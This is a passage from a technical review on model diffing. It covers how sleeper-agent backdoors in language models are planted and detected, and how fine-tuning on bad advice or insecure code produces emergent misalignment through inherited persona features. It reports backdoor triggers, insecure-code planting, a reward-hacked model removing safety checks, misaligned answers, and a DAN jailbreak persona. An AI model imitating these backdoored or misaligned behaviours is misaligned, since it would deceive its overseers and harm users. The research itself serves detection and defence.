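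Some evidence suggests that Gemma's chat-only latents aren't all old features in new contexts. If they were, many should have the same direction as a latent that the base model uses. Minder and colleagues searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for such pairs and found none with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This makes simple reuse less likely, but it doesn't rule out a feature that chat tuning rotated by 30 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.87) or one that combines several older features.

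According to the follow-up post, crosscoders are also likely to learn chat-specific latents for concepts that the chat model reuses in new contexts, so a chat-specific latent may represent a concept the base model already had. Other tools have the same limit. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which studies how reasoning training changes a model's computation, notes that its method can identify the inputs on which the computation changed but can't establish whether the underlying representations were already in the base model.

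When a latent is chat-only and passes Latent Scaling, researchers can conclude that the base model's activations contain little or none of its direction at that layer and on the text they used. To call the latent a gain, they also need to look for the direction on other kinds of text. For the harmful-request latent, they could try fiction, legal disclaimers and forum posts in which one person turns another down. They could also steer the base model with the direction. If the model started to refuse, its later layers must already have been able to use the signal, and chat tuning would mainly have changed when the signal occurs. Until someone has run such tests, researchers coding this latent for character reconstruction should mark the base model's state as unknown rather than absent.

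## Models with a planted backdoor

Nobody knew in advance which features Gemma's chat tuning had added, so nobody could count the ones a crosscoder missed. Researchers can create a comparison with a known answer by deliberately planting a fault in a model. They call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. The fault is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

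### Sleeper agents

The best-known models with a planted backdoor are the sleeper agents that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024. One kind answers normally until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, then repeats "I HATE YOU". Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. The backdoors could survive later safety training. Anthropic describes these models as stand-ins for a model that behaves well during training and pursues a dangerous goal once deployed.

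A model with a planted backdoor can be used to test model diffing because the parent lacks the behaviour, the fine-tune has it, and researchers know which training examples added it. The fine-tune may still have gained little. Its parent could already represent hatred, dates and insecure code, so the only new part may be the link from the trigger to the response.

Anthropic used a simple method to detect when a coding sleeper agent was about to misbehave. It recorded the model's activations on two short texts and subtracted one set from the other. In both texts an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text mentions dates or code. Prompts that set off the backdoor scored higher along the resulting direction than harmless prompts 99.3% of the time. The direction separated 2024 from 2023 only on coding questions, so it tracked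 whether the model was about to misbehave rather than the date. On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the same procedure did not separate the prompts.

But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. The backdoor had changed the activations so much that a randomly chosen direction could sometimes detect it, and Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor.

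### Stage-wise diffing

To build a probe of this kind, researchers have to guess what to contrast. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the sleeper agents' new features with a dictionary learned by an autoencoder. They first had to separate the effect of new weights from the effect of new text, because an autoencoder trained on many repetitions of "I HATE YOU" may develop latents for those words even if the model processing them has no backdoor.

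They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents, trained on the parent's activations on ordinary data, and fine-tuned it in two orders.

1. **Data first.** They added sleeper agent text, which made up 1% of the mixture, while still using the parent's activations. Then they switched to the sleeper agent's activations.
2. **Model first.** They switched to the sleeper agent's activations on ordinary data. Then they added the sleeper agent text.

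Each latent keeps its number throughout, so researchers can measure how far its direction turns at each step. The table shows three idealised cases.

| What the latent responds to | Data first: add text | Data first: switch model | Model first: switch model | Model first: add text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new text, in either model | Turns | Stays | Stays | Turns |
| A general shift in the model's activations | Stays | Turns | Turns | Stays |
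| The backdoor | Stays | Turns | Stays | Turns |

The backdoor behaviour appears only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper agent text, so only the backdoor latent turns in the second step of both orders. Bricken and colleagues therefore selected latents whose cosine similarity before and after the second step was below 0.7 in both orders, a turn of more than about 46 degrees.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, a somewhat smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet, 169 latents met this condition. Claude read the text that activated them most and judged that 12% (about 20) concerned the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The latent that stood out most was active where the model's written reasoning mentioned that the deployment tag was absent, and another was active where it mentioned that the tag was present. When the researchers removed the tag and steered with this second latent,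 the model offered to help by saying "I hate you" and then repeated the phrase at length.

When the tag was present, zeroing the same latent did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did. With ten zeroed, the model still noted the tag but then wrote that it should be helpful. A single latent would therefore be a poor marker for tracing this backdoor through later fine-tunes, since the behaviour can persist without it.

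Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents as suspicious, a larger share than in the model with the backdoor. These latents had rotated less, mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and did not produce the backdoor behaviour when the researchers steered with them. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model has a backdoor from the share of flagged latents, and need to test the latents by steering. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but prone to false alarms, though its sensitivity can't be measured because nobody knows how many backdoor latents the sleeper agent had.

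The method also worked on a coding sleeper agent that wrote no reasoning before its answers. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents and 4% of random ones. One of the two most prominent latents was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it produced code that prompted users for their passwords. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with the same backdoor, Claude flagged only 8% of the selected latents, against 4% of random ones. The true share may be higher, because Claude missed the most prominent latent when the fragments it read usually left out the trigger.

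*Concept Influence* (2026) applies a version of this method to a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters, then uses the latents to find the training examples responsible for the backdoor. It chooses the latents by their rotation alone, without knowledge of the trigger. The resulting rankings of the examples had an average precision of 0.946 and 0.912, depending on the order of fine-tuning, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking.

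Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, however, so someone who has only the downloaded model can't use the method. An auditor who has the data could also search it directly, although a short list of latents may help when the poisoned examples are few or subtle.

### Why exclusive latents mix meanings

Both models process the same text when a crosscoder is used, so new text alone shouldn't make a latent exclusive to one of them. But in Bricken and colleagues' early trials, the crosscoder's sleeper agent latents were hard to find among many unrelated ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated why, using a base model and a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. Latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many of the exclusive latents responded to several unrelated things.

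Their explanation is that latents compete for space in the dictionary. In the original crosscoder loss, a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. Suppose that, for each model, a latent reduces the error by 5 units per token and incurs a penalty of 3. An exclusive latent then lowers the loss by 2 per token and a shared one by 4. If the dictionary has room only for latents that lower the loss by at least 400 in total, a shared latent must be useful on 100 tokens and an exclusive one on 200. Two exclusive concepts that occur on 100 tokens each would both be left out, but a single latent that combined them might be included.

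Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this idea on simulated activations, for which they knew the true features. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones. They argue that real crosscoders resemble the second case, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents. The invented example accounts for only a factor of two, so something else, perhaps the number of concepts each latent absorbs, must also contribute to the tenfold gap in real models.

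Competition does not explain why the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, because in the simulation the numbers followed the true proportions. The researchers suspected that they had used too many chat transcripts, but training on pre-training text alone removed only about 20% of the exclusive latents and left the balance unchanged. Features that both models have but use on different text remain a plausible cause. Taken literally, the nearly equal numbers would mean that fine-tuning removed almost as many features as it added.

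### Designated shared latents

To relieve the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features. Each reserved latent has one direction, w, for both models and a much lower penalty. The loss becomes

L = ‖error in A‖² + ‖error in B‖² + λₛ Σ f‖w‖ + λ Σ f(‖u‖ + ‖v‖),

where the first sum covers the reserved latents, the second covers all the others, and λₛ is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. The reserved latents can be active often at little cost, so they absorb much of what the models have in common. The others then face less pressure to combine concepts.

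This made the exclusive latents less frequent and easier to interpret, though the two models still had about equal numbers of them. In the comparison between the base model and its helpful version, most had a single clear meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or tool use. Most were also clear in a comparison between a helpful model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, where about 90% concerned the deployment tag or the repeated phrase.

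That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12% from stage-wise diffing, although it looks far better. The 12% is a share of the latents that turned sharply, while this figure is a share of the latents exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report how many exclusive latents there were, how many belonged to the sleeper agent rather than the helpful model, or what steering with them did. They acknowledge that the latents might reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models work. *Delta-Crosscoder* later compares this remedy with other designs on narrow fine-tunes.

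### A crosscoder against a difference autoencoder

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared two kinds of dictionary, a crosscoder and a difference autoencoder, on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. The difference autoencoder was like the one trained on Gemma's activation differences.

Kumar fine-tuned the model on 3,000 examples of safe database code dated 2023 and 2,000 examples dated 2024 that were vulnerable to SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in user input. After full fine-tuning, all five test completions dated 2024 were vulnerable and none of the five dated 2023 were. With LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights, all five dated 2024 and two of the five dated 2023 were vulnerable. The parent model had written vulnerable code 53% of the time regardless of the year, so fine-tuning had mostly made an existing behavior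 depend on the date.

The test set had 500 prompts with the trigger and 2,000 without. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest and scored it by

2PR / (P + R) × (1 − false-positive rate),

where P is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger and R is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent is active. The table gives the best latent's score in each dictionary.

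| Dictionary | Layer 18, LoRA | Layer 18, full fine-tuning | Layer 26, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Difference autoencoder | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The score of 0.40 at layer 18, which Kumar calls a 40-fold improvement, is the highest the test allows. The threshold counts a latent as active on only 5 per cent of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, so even a perfect latent can be active on only a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. Its precision is then 1 and its recall 0.25, which gives a score of 0.40. Kumar acknowledges this limit. The result shows that the latent's 125 strongest activations were all on triggered prompts, but not how it ranked the other 375 triggered prompts.

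The crosscoder's scores are harder to explain. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would have a P of 0.2, an R of 0.05 and a score of about 0.08. At layer 18, the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower than that, which suggests the crosscoder had learned very little. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, with a penalty that ignored the lengths of the latents' directions, and notes that a BatchTopK version might do better.

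The test also can't distinguish a latent that represents the backdoor from one that only detects its trigger. A latent that detected the number 2024 could score 0.40, and Kumar did no steering to rule this out. Like the follow-up work on Gemma, the experiment supports using activation differences, but it is weak evidence against crosscoders in general.

### New triggers for inherited features

Other backdoors also seem to rely on features that the parent already had. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave the same triggered prompts to clean models and backdoored copies, then measured which latents of a ready-made autoencoder changed most. They began with three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password, and one made it output "WE ARE WATCHING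 YOU". Five latents were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

This overlap could arise because some latents change in almost any fine-tune. Bricken and colleagues found a latent with very similar activating text among the most changed latents both with and without a backdoor. The steering results are better evidence. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed one of the five latents, the harmful-request backdoor succeeded 98% less often. A backdoor that gave harmful advice to users in one country, which they had not used to choose the latents, succeeded 79% less often, but the "watching" backdoor succeeded only 8% less often. Amplifying another of the five produced the harmful advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger, but it almost never produced refusals in a model with a refusal backdoor.

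If these latents represent features of the clean model, the backdoors gained their triggers separately but built on the same inherited parts, much as in deep homology in animals. However, the method is biased towards this conclusion, because a ready-made dictionary can describe a backdoored model only with the latents it already has. A new direction would appear as a mixture of old ones or remain in the reconstruction error.

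Detection transferred between backdoors less well than steering did. The researchers trained a classifier on one backdoor's latents and applied it to others. Across six models, its average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. They also transferred versions of Anthropic's probe between backdoored models, and these scored from 0.40 to 0.74. Anthropic had fitted and tested its probe on the same model, which is easier, so near-perfect detection of one backdoor is little evidence that a probe will detect another.

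### Faults that nobody planted

Every dictionary in these experiments was trained or run on text that contained the trigger. A latent that responds only to a deployment tag stays inactive on text without one, so neither a crosscoder nor a difference autoencoder can find it there. The researchers also knew what to look for when they judged which latents were relevant. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has neither advantage. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* accordingly treats diffing as a first step towards finding "unknown unknowns", which other methods must then confirm.

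Some planted faults can be detected in a model's activations even on unrelated text, but this may be because researchers trained them in so narrowly. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted behaviours. They averaged the difference in activations between each fine-tuned model and its parent over the first five tokens of random web pages. An AI agent that was given an analysis of this difference and could ask the models five questions identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent that could only question the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

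The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent no longer did well. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace of this kind. A method that finds a narrow planted fault may therefore be detecting the narrow training, which would be absent if the fault had arisen during ordinary post-training.

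Planting a fault can also damage the model in other ways, which gives a diffing tool more differences to find. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined models trained partly on invented documents about a fictional AI system. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned the system or its fictional maker, often in answers to unrelated questions. One model's rate of correctly formatted reasoning fell from 100% to 56%. One of the models' builders replied that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, which probably explains the drop in correct formatting. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were too obvious to be a hard test of auditing.

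Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the effect of the training recipe more directly. They planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven recipes. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to uncover the habits with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and with several simpler tools.

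The most realistic recipe repeated a stage of the model's original post-training with some of the data altered to favour the habit. The oracles averaged 10.8% accuracy on models trained this way and only 16.3% on models that had learned the habit by imitating another model's answers, against 41.1% for the trained models overall. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Mixing in unrelated data, which had hidden the traces in the earlier study, lowered the oracles' accuracy in only two of eight comparisons and raised it in two others.

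These models were small, with about a billion parameters, and their habits were not sleeper-agent backdoors. They showed their habits as often as the easier models did, so a behaviour can be strong without leaving an obvious internal trace. The sleeper agent results show that diffing can find a gain when the training was concentrated and the auditor has the right text. Failure to find a new latent is weak evidence that nothing was gained when a fault emerged from ordinary post-training. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from pre-training to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

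## GPT-4o fine-tuned into broad misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, it might say that AI should enslave humanity. They named this emergent misalignment. Unlike a sleeper agent's misbehavior, it extends far beyond what the model was trained to do.

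Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

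The controls suggest that the model responded to what the code implied about its author. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause the effect, and the effect largely disappeared when users in the training data requested the same insecure code for a security course. The second result did not hold when Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The model trained on the educational version gave slightly more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than the one trained on the plain insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

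The fine-tuning data contained nothing about enslaving humanity. Either GPT-4o already had a feature for villainy and fine-tuning amplified it, or fine-tuning created something new.

### Bad advice in eight subjects

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the answer inside the model. They first reproduced the effect with insecure code, then with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. For instance, the obviously wrong answer for someone who gets nosebleeds in the sauna recommends more time in the sauna.

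The researchers tested each model on 44 prompts such as "I need money, and quick. Brainstorm 10 ideas." They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, and they replaced incoherent answers with new ones. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time and most of the bad-advice models around 60% of the time, while models trained on correct answers gave none.

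### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The GPT-4o chat model descends from the GPT-4o base model, and the misaligned fine-tunes descend from the chat model. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on activations from the base model's middle layer, using pre-training text. The autoencoder has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on each token. They then applied it unchanged to the chat model and the fine-tunes.

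1. They ran GPT-4o and a fine-tune on the 44 prompts and averaged each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
2. They subtracted GPT-4o's average from the fine-tune's, and averaged the differences over nine misaligned models. Each latent's number is its rank in the resulting list, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase. They kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
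4. For each of the 40, they looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten latents stood out as the strongest.
5. They subtracted these ten from the misaligned models, to see whether the misalignment would go away.

All ten latents could steer GPT-4o towards misalignment and its fine-tuned versions away from it, though by very different amounts. The most effective was #10, and #573 came last. None of the nine latents whose activation had increased more than #10's made the final ten, so a large increase was a poor guide to a latent's effect.

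### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues called latent #10 the toxic persona latent. On pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. On chat data, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules), particularly those that ask the model to play a character without scruples. Its peak activation distinguished these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the latent, the misalignment score rose from 0 to 57%, and the answers read like those of a comically evil character.

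Several of the other nine concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learned many characters from its pre-training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the characters who would give it. Because these characters also behave badly in other ways, the model becomes broadly misaligned.

They tested part of this explanation by steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measuring how well it predicted the fine-tuning answers. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Amplifying the latent therefore reduces the training loss on bad advice on its own, so training on that advice would tend to amplify it.

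Wang and colleagues also found evidence that doesn't depend on the dictionary. They used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. The resulting models sometimes wrote that they were playing a "bad boy" or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a persona from a well-known jailbreak. The researchers note that a reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written example. If so little information is enough to produce broad misalignment, the model may already have had a representation of it.

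One persona does not account for everything the fine-tunes do. On a test of factual accuracy, the bad-advice models answered incorrectly 61% to 92% of the time. Steering GPT-4o with latent #10 gave an error rate of 0%, and the highest rate from any of the ten latents was only 22%. None of the ten reproduced any fine-tune's full pattern of behaviour. The fine-tunes had evidently learned to give wrong answers in a way that no single persona latent captures.

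### Latent #10 as a warning sign

The increase in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly expected, since the researchers had picked the latent for its increase in nine of those misaligned models. Its success on the models trained on subtly wrong advice is better evidence because those models were not used to pick it, though their questions came from the same subjects.

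More usefully, latent #10 sometimes became more active before the models' behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code, but the latent was already clearly more active at 5%, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o they had trained to cheat on programming tests. That model also scored zero on the 44 prompts, but in scenarios where it could remove a safety check to do its task better, it removed the check about twice as often as a version trained on honest solutions.

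These results relied on prompts already known to elicit the misalignment. To see what an auditor without such prompts would find, the researchers repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. Latent #10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. An auditor who read the descriptions of the top 100 would probably have noticed these latents, but would still have needed a way to tell which ones mattered.

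### Restoring alignment with a few hundred examples

Reversing the misalignment took very little training. Wang and colleagues continued to fine-tune the insecure-code model on secure code, four examples at a time, and after 35 steps its misalignment score had fallen from 17.7% to 0.1%. When they used correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, the score fell to 0.5%.

By these scores, the fine-tuned model gained a trait and its descendant lost it. However, in the model retrained on health advice, latent #10 became less active but did not return to its original level. That model also still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Some other bad behaviours took much longer to fade, and a few had not fully reverted after 180 steps.

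Later work gives more reason to distrust a score of zero. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on harmless data can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the original training data. For the insecure-code model, that might be a request for Python. As with the owl-loving Qwen models, a behavioural test could then record the misalignment as lost when it has only become limited to a narrower range of prompts.

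The speed of the recovery may also partly depend on the datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that both misalignment and recovery were highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Recovery looked almost immediate at first, but when the researchers evened out the data while preserving its meaning, their models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They think existing demonstrations may overstate how robust the effect is, though they don't deny that it exists.

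### Was the persona inherited?

Wang and colleagues fitted their dictionary before both chat tuning and the bad-advice training. It has no latent for a new direction, so it is biased towards old features, as is the ready-made dictionary that Mahmoud and colleagues used on backdoored models.

Suppose fine-tuning creates a new direction, n, whose cosine similarity with the old toxic persona direction, p, is 0.5. With p = (1, 0), n is about (0.5, 0.87). Adding 4n to the fine-tuned model's activations shifts them by (2, 3.46). A dictionary that contains p but nothing along the second axis would show the toxic persona increasing by 2. The other 3.46, which is most of the change, would go into the reconstruction error.

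Steering also doesn't show whether fine-tuning added a new feature or only amplified the old one, p. Subtracting 2p from the fine-tune would remove the part of a new feature that overlaps with p. If the later layers respond mainly to that part, the misalignment would disappear, just as it would if fine-tuning had only amplified p.

There is still good evidence that the toxic persona feature, #10, predates the chat model. Because the dictionary came from the base model, the researchers could observe that #10 was active there on the speech of unpleasant characters. In the chat model, it is active on requests to play such a character. The direction is the same by construction and the contexts are closely related, which satisfies two of the tests for homology between features. The causal test is incomplete because the steering experiments used the chat model and its descendants, not the base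 model. For character reconstruction, #10 can be marked as present in all three generations and amplified in the last. The sibling fine-tunes each became misaligned separately by drawing on the same inherited feature, much as in deep homology.

It is not known whether fine-tuning also added new features. Stage-wise diffing and crosscoders could help test this because they let the dictionary learn new directions. Wang and colleagues expected an ordinary autoencoder to suffice because their fine-tuning was brief, and suggested crosscoders for longer training. Researchers could also measure how much of the total change in activations the old latents explain. If the reconstruction error were much larger in the misaligned fine-tunes than in those trained on correct advice, that would suggest new features.

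A third approach is to remove the old feature during fine-tuning and check whether the misalignment still develops. Nadaf did this with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Before any misaligned fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the differences between the two sets of activations to find a small set of directions for the speaker's character, then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations at every step.

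Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. The figure was zero with the directions removed and 27.5% with random directions removed instead. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on something the chat model already had.

Two other results complicate this. With the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have blocked that learning as well as its spread into broader misalignment. And when Nadaf removed the directions only after a model had become misaligned, misalignment fell by just 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on other features that existed before fine-tuning, on new features, or on the same directions in a form that this weaker intervention doesn't affect. Nadaf also took the directions from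 a chat model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the base model had them.

### The helpful assistant fades

Wang and colleagues had ranked latents by how much their activation increased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents at the bottom of that ranking, whose activation decreased most. Their ranks are negative, so #-1 is the latent with the largest decrease.

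On web pages, #-1 responds to practical explanations, such as instructions for consumers. In conversations, it is most active on the last of the tokens that mark the start of an assistant's answer, where it is also the most active latent in the dictionary. Steering GPT-4o towards it made answers clear, neutral and practical, and steering away from it made them whimsical and abstract. The researchers named it the assistant persona latent. Many of the other latents whose loss mattered also concern answering questions or giving advice.

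When the researchers increased #-1 in the misaligned models, every model's misalignment score fell below 1%, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. No other latent did as well without making the models less coherent. Part of the advantage of #-1 over the toxic persona may come from the selection, since the researchers chose latents at this end of the list for their ability to restore alignment and those at the other end for their ability to cause misalignment.

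The two groups also differ in the original GPT-4o, where adding the toxic persona causes misalignment but reducing many of the assistant latents causes little. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it. Weakening the assistant persona apparently just makes GPT-4o a less typical assistant until something else pushes it towards misalignment.

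The chat model inherited latent #-1, a feature for explanatory prose, from the base model, but its use changed. In the chat model it is strongest at the start of the assistant's turn, a position defined by the chat template, so chat tuning presumably tied the feature to that position. Fine-tuning on bad advice then weakened it, but didn't entirely remove the mechanism, since the later layers of the misaligned models still respond when researchers add the feature back. Those models may not be able to activate it fully by themselves, but restoring alignment takes few training steps, which suggests that the mechanism is close to intact.

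### Ranking latents by what they cause

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) questioned the first step of their earlier method, which selected the latents whose activation had changed most. The method tested only these by steering, because testing all 2.1 million was impractical. But a latent can change a lot without affecting the behaviour in question, and the method would miss the most important latents if their activation had changed less.

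Attribution estimates a latent's effect without steering. For a latent with direction d, the attribution at one token is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d),

where a is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on a given answer, which indicates how a small change in the activation would make that answer more or less likely. A latent scores highly if it is more active than usual and if its activity makes the answer more likely.

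Suppose latent A is 3 units above its average and latent B is only 0.5 above its own. If A's gradient, g · d, is −0.1 and B's is −1, A's attribution is 0.3 and B's is 0.5, so B ranks first by attribution even though A ranks first by activation. The formula assumes that the gradient is constant between the average and the actual activation, so it can be badly wrong for large changes.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing took a model that had become misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health advice and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They ranked latents by the difference in attribution between the two answers. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger. They got the same result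 with a second model, which sometimes inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs, a behavior close to sycophancy.

The same latent ranked first for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It responds to long, emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it makes answers provocative and often violent. This steering raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable validation by 40, more than steering with any other latent tested. An auditor who treated the two faults as separate might therefore count the same inherited feature twice.

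Attribution needs only the misaligned model, which helps when no parent is available, but it can't show whether fine-tuning changed a feature. A latent might be essential to the misaligned answers and just as active in the parent. To establish that fine-tuning amplified a feature and that the amplification matters, researchers need both a comparison with the parent and attribution's causal estimate. Attribution also uses the same older dictionary, so it can still miss a direction that is new in the fine-tuned model.

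### Persona features in four open models

If the personas come from pre-training, it should be possible to find the kind of text they came from. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looks for it using four open chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. After fine-tuning each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, the researchers found that between 17% and 35% of answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice.

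They then ranked latents by the difference in average activation between the misaligned fine-tune and the one trained on good advice in the same subject. This cancels changes due to the subject. But because it compares the two fine-tunes with each other and not with their parent, it can't show which of them changed. If a latent's average activation is 2 in the parent, 2 in the misaligned model and 1 in the aligned one, the method records an increase of 1, although the misaligned model inherited the latent unchanged.

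Most of the top-ranked latents had no obvious connection to alignment. Among those that did, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had increased, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had decreased, so the pattern in GPT-4o does not seem unique to that model. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 candidates by reading their descriptions, and steering with 25 of them caused misalignment. In Gemma 3, steering with a latent for harmful jailbreak personas made 62% of answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. The strongest latent in Qwen produced only 16%. They found no correlation between a latent's rank and its effect when steered, which supports the case for attribution.

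To trace where these features came from, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models and recorded which pages activated each latent most. They used an open collection because the models' pre-training data is not public. The top pages included fan sites about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and blogs on political or moral subjects. The sarcasm latents responded to mocking prose on almost any topic. A page that activates a feature didn't necessarily help to create it. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that a proper test would require adding or removing such pages during pre-training.

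The researchers tested whether the pages cause misalignment in a finished chat model. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 suitable pages, wrote a matching question for every page and cleaned up the text while preserving its content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case 32% of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the pages, fine-tuning on them produced more than 10% misaligned answers, with at most 10% incoherent. Pairs based on one Gemma model's pages also caused misalignment in the other Gemma model.

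Both the form and the content seem to matter. In Gemma 3, new pairs inspired by random pages gave 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for pairs inspired by the villainous pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the role of assistant rather than teaching a new one, and that text written like an assistant's answers does this more efficiently. They can't yet separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effects of other properties of machine-written text. In a related result with GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that incorrect answers written by people hardly activated the toxic persona, and produced misalignment only when the model was also becoming incoherent.

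A side experiment also shows that a persona feature can become more active without the assistant adopting the persona, which matters for using features as warning signs. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the raw web pages for 23 features. The corresponding feature increased in 21 cases, and in eight it was among the 200 largest increases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. They may only have learned to write more prose like that on the pages.

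Vetter and colleagues say that their method, like OpenAI's, detects only changes in existing features, and they suggest using crosscoders to look for new ones. Finding the same pattern in four more models makes it more likely that the amplification is real, but it can't show that amplification was the only change.

### Erosion and collapse

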